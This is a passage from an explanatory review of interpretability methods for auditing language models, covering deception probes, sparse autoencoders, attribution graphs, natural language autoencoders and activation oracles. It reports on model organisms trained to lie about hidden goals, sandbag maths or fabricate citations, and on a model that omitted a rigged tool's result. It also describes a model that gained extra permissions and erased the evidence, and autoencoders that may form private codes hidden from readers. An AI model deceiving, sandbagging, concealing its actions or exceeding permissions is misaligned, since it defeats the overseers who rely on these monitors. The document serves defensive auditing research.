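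Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The task also made it easy to leave the hint out of the chain of thought, because a model can follow a hint without any written reasoning. A plan with many steps is probably harder to carry out without writing some of it down. An assessor should therefore take a dangerous plan in the chain of thought seriously, but can't treat a harmless-looking chain of thought as a full account of why the model refused.

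## Reading internal states with probes and sparse autoencoders

A model's activations can contain information that its chain of thought leaves out. If a model denies having a hidden goal, its activations may show whether the denial resembles its honest answers or its lies. The usual tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that reads one property, chosen in advance, from the activations. Sparse autoencoders don't require anyone to choose a property first, so they can also reveal properties that nobody thought to look for.

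### Building a probe

The best-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes how to build one. Researchers create labelled examples by taking true statements, cutting off the last five words, and placing each remaining fragment after two instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to deceive. A fragment such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as" is the same in both versions, so any difference in the model's activations on those words must come from the instruction.

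The researcher then records the activations at one layer and fits a linear classifier:

score = w · h + b

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights with one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Logistic regression chooses w and b so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A simpler method sets w to the difference between two averages:

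w = average deceptive activation − average honest activation

If activations had only two numbers, with an honest average of (1, 2) and a deceptive average of (3, 1), w would be (2, −1). With b set to zero, the honest average scores 0 and the deceptive average 5. A new activation of (2.5, 1) scores 4, so it looks more like deception. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and each token has a separate activation at every layer, so the researcher also has to choose a layer and decide whether to average the scores over a whole answer.

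The next step is to choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. Cooney and colleagues run it on ordinary conversations and set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of them.

Finally, the researcher tests the probe on new situations. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) show in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* why testing on new examples of the same kind isn't enough. They measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive example higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Three of their five deception probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.000 on facts from the training dataset that were held out of training. The best probe scored 0.706 on role-play scenarios in which the model's character had a reason to lie.

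Most of the probes did much better on a different set of scenarios, with AUROCs above 0.95. But in that set, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in the system prompt. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a stricter design, in which a probe is trained on one type of lie and tested on others.

### When deception is rare

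Even a good probe gives mostly false alarms if very few transcripts are deceptive. Take a probe that catches 95% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and apply it to a million transcripts, of which one in 10,000 is deceptive. It catches 95 of the 100 deceptive transcripts but also flags 9,999 honest ones. In general, if t is the share of deceptive transcripts that the probe catches, f is its false-alarm rate and r is the share of transcripts that are deceptive, then

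P(deceptive, given an alarm) = t × r / (t × r + f × (1 − r))

In this example the result is 95/10,094, or 0.94%, so more than 99% of alarms are wrong. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it measures how often a deceptive example scores higher than an honest one, regardless of how rare deception is.

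The probe is still useful for choosing which transcripts to read. Reviewers could find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones by reading about 10,000 transcripts instead of a million. A slower second check, perhaps by another language model, could further reduce the number they need to read, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the probe.

Long tasks also make false alarms more likely. If a probe checks each step of an agent's work with a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest run of 200 steps has an 87% chance of setting off at least one alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

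The same probe is more useful to an assessor who asks a single direct question. If the prior chance that the model is lying about a hidden goal is 5%, an alarm raises it to 83%, and no alarm lowers it to about 0.3%. But these figures hold only if the probe works as well on that lie as on the lies used to measure its accuracy.

### Lies unlike the training examples

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold. Correcting it reduced the share caught to 73.2%, which means the probe would miss about 27 of every 100 deceptive answers instead of at most four.

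Cooney and colleagues then tested this probe and three other detectors on 31 open-weight models with two billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told or pressured the model to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. So size alone doesn't seem to make probes fail, although the researchers cite earlier work in which similar probes did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

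Lies that came from training were much harder to detect. The team built 13 model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. One fabricated academic citations in answers about AI safety, another underperformed on maths questions in English, and all of them denied their behaviour when asked. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's score fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on lies that came from training, barely better than guessing.

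The probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated them well. An assessor who has no confirmed lies of the relevant kind can't easily choose a better threshold.

A second probe, which reads the activations after the question "Did you lie in the last message?", did somewhat better, with its balanced accuracy falling from 0.81 to 0.65. A separate language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, but this score is partly an artefact, because the researchers had kept only cases in which the chain of thought revealed the hidden belief.

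That selection was hard to avoid. The researchers define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model that has learned to call the sky green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might produce the words by habit. To label a test example as a lie, researchers need separate evidence of what the model believes, such as its reasoning or its behaviour on another task, so the test excludes lies that leave no such evidence.

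### What the probe has learned to detect

A probe can also perform well by detecting something that usually accompanies lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an ordinary assistant.

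At first, true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false answers followed the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then put both kinds of answer after the same character prompt. In a separate compliance test, they made the correct answer break an instruction. For example, a model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

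| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, including true answers that break an instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

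A score far below 0.5 means the probe usually ranked the two answers in the wrong order. In the compliance test, most of the earlier probes scored the obedient wrong answer as more honest. They had apparently learned to detect disobedience, which accompanies dishonesty in much of their training data. This is a problem for safety testing because an assessor may well want to catch a model that lies when told to.

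The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Its perfect compliance score is expected, because its training data broke the link between truth and obedience. Its score of 0.976 with the character prompts is better evidence, because its training examples didn't include those characters. But other misleading cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the compliance test and two similar tests, yet scored 0.171 with the shared character prompts.

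### Larger training sets and richer probes

The newest results are much better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 sources and trained probes on them. Some of these probes combine activations from several layers and many tokens. In almost all of the transcripts, either an earlier part of the conversation showed that the statement was false or the truth was common knowledge.

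The researchers tested the probes on agents that had a secret harmful task alongside their ordinary work. In SHADE-Arena, one of the two test environments, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Performance was still rising when they ran out of training data. However, they set the alarm thresholds on the test data, so the false-alarm rate could be higher on new tasks. They acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

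Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on eight model organisms, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one that they added. The probes had to distinguish a model's false denial of its own hidden goal from true denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and only 0.63 on the model that underperformed in maths. The last figure rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

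For this task, though, an assessor may not need a probe. The researchers also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting the lie and denying it. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most complex probe, and it uses token probabilities, which an assessor can get without access to activations. Both methods require the assessor to ask about the right goal.

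A probe's detection rate can also depend on the system prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues added a model organism that they trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. When the system prompt described the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials. When the prompt described a free user, the probe caught 2%, no more than its false-alarm rate. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal while talking to free users. An assessor who tested only the free version could therefore miss the goal even with an excellent probe.

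### From reading a property to showing that it matters

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about a property, but the model may not use that information. A probe can perfectly read a direction in the activations even if the later layers give that direction zero weight, so that it has no effect on the output. For example, a probe might recognise requests about nerve agents while the model's refusal depends on a few alarming words.

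Steering tests for an effect by adding a direction to the activations, or removing one, and observing what changes:

new activation = h + α × v

Here v is the direction and α sets the strength. In the two-number example, adding the probe's direction (2, −1) to the average honest activation (1, 2) gives (3, 1), the average deceptive activation. If the model then starts to lie, the direction can affect its behaviour. Removing the direction from a model that is already lying tests whether the lie depends on that direction. The two tests can give different results, because another mechanism may produce the same lie.

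Bajwa and Poesio steered the same small model they had probed. For deception, logistic regression found the best direction for detecting lies in new situations, but the difference between average activations usually worked better for steering. Probes detected high-stakes situations best at layer 20 of 32, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10. A failed attempt to steer with a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property it detects.

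They measured the effect of steering in two ways. In the first, the model read a transcript of an honest assistant, and they recorded how likely the model was to answer "yes" when asked whether the assistant was being deceptive. In the second, the model wrote its own reply under steering, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the reply for deception from 1 to 10. On the role-play scenarios, steering at double strength moved the yes-or-no answers about a third of the way towards those for deceptive transcripts. The ratings of the model's own replies moved by at most 1.3 points.

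So steering can change what a model says about deception without making it much more deceptive. The opposite happened with sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false beliefs. At one setting, the average sycophancy rating rose from about 1 to more than 9, while the yes-or-no answers moved in the wrong direction. The result is harder to interpret because the text also became much less coherent at that setting. Strong steering can cause general damage to a model, so an assessor should check coherence and also steer with a random direction of the same size. The ratings came from only 24 replies per setting, and nobody had checked the grader against human judgement.

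### How a sparse autoencoder breaks up an activation

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels. An encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths, z1, z2 and so on, most of which are zero. A decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, d1, d2 and so on, and adds the results to a constant b:

reconstruction = b + z1 × d1 + z2 × d2 + …

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

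loss = |x − reconstruction|² + λ × (|z1| + |z2| + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction error, while the second penalises the use of many or strong features. The constant λ sets the balance between them. For example, one reconstruction might use two features with a total strength of 2 and have a squared error of 0.04, while another uses ten features with a total strength of 5 and has a squared error of 0.01. With λ at 0.02, the losses are 0.08 and 0.11, so training favours the two-feature version. With λ at 0.005, they are 0.05 and 0.035, so training favours the ten-feature version. A common alternative drops the second term and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

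The features are unlabeled after training, so researchers have language models label them from sample texts and score the labels. Averaging these scores over all features can make the set look more interpretable than it is, because thousands of rare, simple features can outweigh a few common ones that nobody can interpret.

Anyone who looks only at a sparse autoencoder's features will miss whatever its reconstruction leaves out. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction error may be a poor measure of how useful an autoencoder is in practice.

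### Features with "deception" in their labels

An assessor might try to detect deception by checking whether features labelled "deception" become active. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Secret Agenda*, using a game based on *Secret Hitler*, in which players belong to secret teams. The model secretly led one team, the other players asked which side it was on, and lying gave it the best chance of winning. All 38 models in the study lied at least once, although some played as few as two games.

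The researchers then used a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models to examine lies. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" stayed inactive in most examples. Only one related feature, with a label about secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

Steering also failed. The team turned more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B up or down, and the model continued to lie about its role. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool worked for at least some topics.

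One plausible explanation is that these features respond to text about deception, such as a news report on misinformation, whereas a lying model may write a plain sentence like "I am a Snail". The labels could also be wrong, or the dictionaries could lack the relevant features, since training with different random seeds produces different features. The study was small, and a lie in a game that rewards lying may differ internally from an attempt to deceive a user. Still, the results give assessors good reason not to treat an inactive "deception" feature as evidence of honesty.

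The same researchers had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that invited insider trading, and the overall pattern of feature activity separated the cases where the model made the trade from those where it refused. But the features that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". Those features may have responded only to the text of a trade, so the result doesn't show that the autoencoder detected deception.

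### Google DeepMind's comparison with simple probes

Simple probes are a natural baseline for sparse autoencoders because both use the same activations. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well the two methods recognise harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different sources, with new tricks for getting past refusals. They also included harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat the text in capitals.

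An ordinary linear probe did better on the new prompts than classifiers built on the autoencoder's features. The researchers had expected the reverse, because they thought a classifier that used only a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns. The linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. The best single feature couldn't fit the training examples. A classifier with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

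The team trained another linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions to measure what the autoencoder had lost. On familiar prompts, this probe scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations, but on new prompts it scored 0.048 lower. The missing information mattered more on new prompts, where an assessor most needs the detector to work.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Across 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over simple baselines, even with little training data or unreliable labels. After disappointing results in its own work and several other studies, the DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and turned to other work, including comparing models and studying models that researchers had trained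 to deceive. It kept autoencoders as one of its tools.

### The case for using them to discover things

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the negative results come from tasks in which the researcher already knows which concept to look for. If an assessor wants to detect harmful intent and has labelled examples, a probe can learn directly from them. An autoencoder is more useful when the question is open, such as which properties distinguish the requests a model refuses from those it answers. The assessor can rank the autoencoder's features by how much they differ between the two groups and read the labels of the top few.

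In the DeepMind study, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. This presumably helped the linear probe as well, since it might otherwise have learned to treat questions as harmless.

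Researchers can sometimes make the same discoveries with simpler methods than sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in their datasets by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest. Autoencoders also take a lot of computation to train, so an assessor with limited time should probably try the simpler method first.

Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to part of DeepMind's reasoning in an online exchange about the results. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce classifiers that work better in new situations, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well autoencoders break up activations. Marks also expects most of the value of interpretability to come from cases where nobody can collect examples that isolate the problem. For instance, it may be hard to find data that distinguishes a model giving its own best answer from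 one giving the answer it expects a human to believe. A probe trained on cases where the two answers agree can't distinguish them.

This objection seems right about the experiment, but it doesn't help an assessor who needs a detector now. For a known property with good examples, the evidence favours an ordinary probe. An autoencoder's features can suggest what else to test, and the assessor can write new prompts to check each suggestion.

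### Tracing the causes of one output

Neither a probe nor a list of active features shows how a model got from a prompt to an answer. An attribution graph tries to show this for one output. Researchers first replace parts of the model with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input by way of a few features. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token:

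contribution = strength of the earlier feature × weight of its connection to the later one

A feature with a strength of 2 and a connection weight of 0.6 contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The full graph is very large, so the researchers remove the small contributions and often group similar features by hand.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used this method on a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which supports the idea that it used the state as an intermediate step.

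A graph for the nerve agent request might suggest that the refusal depends on features for chemical weapons, or only on features for a particular phrase. The assessor could then steer those features and reword the request to see whether the refusal changes. But the graph covers only one token and describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original.

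## Translating internal states into text

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs still need an expert to interpret their output. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, whose output anyone can read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes it as a pair of language models, one that turns an activation into text and one that turns the text back into an activation. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and has since used it on newer models, including Opus 4.8.

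### The round trip

Both language models start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a prompt to describe an activation, which is inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go. It writes four or five snippets of text. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and produces an estimate of the activation.

Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over activations from a large body of text:

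loss = average of |h − reconstruction|²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to a length of 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes sample descriptions, and training makes the descriptions that lead to smaller errors more likely.

The researchers report their results as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − loss / average of |h − mean activation|²

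An autoencoder that always guesses the mean activation gets a score of 0, and one that reconstructs every activation perfectly gets a score of 1. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it, so guessing the mean gives a loss of 0.5. Reconstructing them as (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8) gives a loss of 0.2 and a score of 0.6. Reconstructing them as (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) gives a loss of 0.1 and a score of 0.8. Anthropic's autoencoders for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

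The loss compares only lists of numbers. Nothing in it requires the text to be true, or even readable.

### Why training starts with summaries

An ordinary copy of the model has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense when given one. In some early runs that started from such a copy, the text became garbled even though the reconstruction score rose.

The team therefore added a starting phase. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text cut off at random points and described what a language model must be "thinking about" at the cutoff. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This phase alone typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During main training, a penalty for drifting too far from the starting style helped keep the text readable.

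The verbalizer learns to describe a model's thoughts from another model's guesses about them. The reconstruction score is a poor check on those guesses. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment in which an autoencoder that started from implausible claims reached nearly the same score as the standard one, though only about a tenth as many of its claims were judged plausible.

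The method also takes a lot of computation. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical, and auditors have to choose which parts to examine. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text so that one description could cover it all. This helped reveal when a model was inventing a result over many tokens, but it hid a secret word that was clearest at a single token.

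An auditor may not need to train a new autoencoder for every version of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that the same autoencoder could be reused on lightly fine-tuned copies of a model. Reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model they tested.

### Unprompted replies in Russian

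Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one such transcript, the user mentioned vodka, and the model answered in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user even at tokens before "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, which is consistent with something earlier having triggered the switch.

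The team then searched the verbalizer's descriptions of five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, for language names. The language of the reply appeared in the descriptions well before the model began writing in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This makes it unlikely that the verbalizer was naming languages at random.

Because the model seemed to focus so heavily on the user's "real" language, the researchers suspected a fault in its training data. Someone might have translated foreign prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, which would train the model to infer a user's native language from slight cues and reply in it. The researchers searched the data for such pairs and found them. This is good evidence because it comes from outside the autoencoder. An even stronger test would be to retrain the model without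 those pairs and see whether the behaviour disappears.

### The rigged tool

In another test during the same audit, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result. According to the system prompt, the user couldn't see the tool's output, but the model was supposed to report results accurately.

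The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later used that answer instead of the tool's. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive the user.

They checked the first part of this account with an attribution graph. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model processed the problem, and they contributed more to the final answer than a feature for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's output. The graph therefore supports the explanation of where 491 came from, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model intended to deceive anyone.

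An assessor might have thought of both hypotheses without an autoencoder. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave two older Claude models a short description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. For the rigged tool, both models put the published cause first in all ten attempts. For the language switching, Opus 4.1 included the published cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. The researchers wrote the descriptions after the causes were known, which may have made guessing easier. Still, the results suggest that finding out which hypothesis is right is often harder than thinking of it.

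### Hidden codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor could improve their score by developing a private code. The word "formal", for example, might come to stand for something unrelated to formality that the reconstructor could decode but a human reader could not.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a code in the descriptions by altering them before reconstruction. Shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. If the descriptions had relied on a code that depended on exact wording or order, the score should have fallen more. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences did lower the score substantially, but it also removed ordinary information.

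In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes that this test could miss. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false statements. For the affected details, changing the false word altered the reconstruction in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8% to 23% with one trained separately. A paraphrase keeps a false statement false, so it would probably preserve such a code.

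Replacing the reconstructor is therefore a useful second test. Denamganaï tried this on two publicly released autoencoders and found no sign of a private code in the one for Qwen2.5-7B. The one for Gemma 3 12B did show signs of a private code, because its own reconstructor worked better with its descriptions than an outside reconstructor did.

### False statements about the input

Descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading, a failure known as confabulation. For example, the verbalizer described a text on Korean history as mentioning a historical source that was relevant to the subject but didn't appear in the text.

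Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims of this kind and check them against the text. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore advise looking for repeated themes and distrusting single details.

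The reconstructor was little help in separating true claims from false ones. On average, deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time in descriptions from the released Qwen autoencoder, and only about 2% of the changes clearly affected the reconstruction. The method can miss real effects, so the true figure is probably higher. But the reconstruction held up under paraphrasing and got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests it depended mainly on the general subject.

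Denamganaï tested whether these descriptions help a reader check the details of a conversation. A language model judge had to tell a true account of the conversation from versions with one or two details changed. On a scale where 0% means the evidence didn't help and 100% means perfect ranking, the judge scored 12% with the Qwen descriptions, about 25% with the Gemma ones, and 92% to 100% with the transcript itself. Each description came from a single token near the end of the conversation, so it could hardly have included every detail. But the Qwen descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation they came from, which supports the advice to trust themes.

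Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims in an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B by adding a reward for claims that a judge could verify. When they used this reward throughout training, the text became vague, since a vague statement is rarely false. Adding it only for a short final phase worked better. They also found that longer training can make an autoencoder less useful for some audits even as its reconstruction improves.

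### Claims about what the model believes

An assessor can check a claim about the input by reading the input, but has no text against which to check a claim about the model's internal reasoning, such as "the model suspects a trick". Claims about internal reasoning are the main reason to use the method. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), acknowledges that they are harder to verify.

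A verbalizer's accuracy about the passage a model is reading doesn't show that it is accurate about the model's beliefs. The verbalizer was first trained to summarise text, and it can infer a lot about a passage from its general subject. It has never had feedback on whether its statements about beliefs were true, because nobody had the correct answers.

Suppose the verbalizer wrote "honest" when an activation indicated deception and vice versa, and the reconstructor learned to reverse the two words. Every reconstruction would be just as good as before, but human readers would be wrong every time. Denamganaï proves more generally that no reconstruction score, however high, can show that readers will understand the descriptions correctly. The starting phase makes a complete reversal unlikely in practice, but it can't rule out smaller errors of the same kind.

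*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) draws a related distinction between identifying a state and explaining what it does. In its example, a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, in which case the claim about the model's decision could be false without affecting the score.

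In an audit described by Bazzani and Mossing, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, found a way to gain extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. The autoencoder described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. The transcript shows that the model removed the evidence, but its motive is an inference. The same problem affects descriptions that suggest a model knows it is being tested, because the underlying state might only register that the prompt looks artificial.

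The advice to trust repeated themes is also less reliable for claims about the model's beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested it only on claims about the input. If the verbalizer tends to describe caution as suspicion, it may repeat the error at every token where the model is cautious.

Šekrst and Geld suggest reporting the verbalizer's error rate for checkable claims and treating it as a minimum for claims that nobody can check. They also want auditors to mark any untested claim about a state's purpose as a hypothesis. This seems sensible, although the error rate for uncheckable claims could be higher or lower than the rate for checkable ones.

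Dingeto proposes changing the model under study so that chosen facts are easier to verify. During training, small classifiers predict these facts from the activations, and the model receives a penalty if they fail. A separate probe can then check the verbalizer's claims. In a model with 160 million parameters, the probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the special training. But the developer has to choose the facts in advance and needs correct labels for them. In this experiment, the facts were whether particular words were present, which is much easier to label than a hidden intention.

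### Asking questions with activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about the instructions in a hidden system prompt, such as what tone the assistant should take. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In a third task, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the activations it received.

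An assessor can ask an oracle directly whether a model is hiding something. The oracle has learned from correct answers, which the verbalizer does not get after its starting phase. Training an oracle probably also takes much less compute. Karvonen and Chua's team needed 90 hours of GPU time for a model with 70 billion parameters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 576 hours (16 GPUs for a day and a half) on the main training phase for a model with 27 billion. The two teams used different chips, so the comparison is rough.

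But the known answers mostly concern the text around the activation, so an oracle that answers a question about a secret belief is going beyond its training, just as a verbalizer is. Its answers also depend on the question's wording. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rewordings changed their own oracles' scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, invented an irrelevant story about memorable brand names.

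A question can also suggest its own answer. If an assessor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may say yes because that sounds plausible. The verbalizer mentioned Russian without such a prompt, so its description is better evidence that the idea came from the activation. The assessor would also have found it hard to think of the right question beforehand. An oracle is more convenient for checking a specific suspicion, but the assessor should ask the question in several ways and try it on activations where the answer is known to be no.

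Either method might just be reconstructing the nearby text and commenting on it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this as the usual objection to methods that express activations in words. Reconstruction can't fully explain the results, because both methods have recovered secret words that a model had learned never to write. But an assessor should always check whether someone reading only the transcript would have reached the same conclusion.

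### Whether the state changed the outcome

Even an accurate description, like a probe, may show only that some information was present, not that the model used it. To show that a hint in the prompt mattered, for example, researchers have to test the model without it.

Karvonen and colleagues used this idea in their 2026 study to test autoencoders, oracles and sparse autoencoders on ordinary behaviour. In one example, the parameter names "max" and "min" led Gemma 3 27B to misread a short program that generated random numbers. It made the error in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

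Claude Opus 4.8 had to judge 1,294 predictions of this kind about Gemma, some true and some false, by deciding whether each edit to the prompt would substantially change the behaviour. With only the transcript, its AUROC was 0.814. It scored 0.808 with the natural language autoencoder, 0.810 with the oracle and 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder, so none of the tools helped. They did not help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural language autoencoder.

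The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The edit changed the behaviour in 479 cases, and the description stated the cause in only three of them. Some descriptions were misleading. Gemma once looked up a streamer called "xqc" whom the user hadn't mentioned, because it had copied the name from another tool's default setting. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers in general, and Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

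It isn't clear whether the activations lack information about what caused an answer or the verbalizer's descriptions leave it out. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside one option, and used the descriptions to judge whether the mark had caused a wrong answer. Neither their improvements nor longer training made much difference, and they suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. But Denamganaï found, in a similar test on two other models, that a linear probe could detect whether a hint had caused the answer. The descriptions never mentioned the hint, so in those models, at least, the verbalizer omitted some information that the activations contained.

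The tools in the study by Karvonen and colleagues could only read activations. An assessor who can also change them has a more direct test, and the reconstructor makes it fairly easy:

steering direction = reconstruction from edited text − reconstruction from original text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Opus 4.6, using a system prompt that rewarded even numbers and a user request for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, calculated the steering direction and added it to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. This shows that the state affected the choice. Šekrst and Geld point out that it doesn't show whether the state was a belief, a record of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain answers.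 The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

An assessor can often edit the prompt and run the model again, as Karvonen and colleagues did to get their correct answers. A full investigation of one behaviour cost them about one or two dollars, excluding the cost of running the model under study. Editing the prompt is a better first step than steering when the suspected cause is in the prompt, but steering is more useful when it is an internal state, such as a hidden goal, that no simple edit would remove.

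## Checking an interpretability method before relying on it

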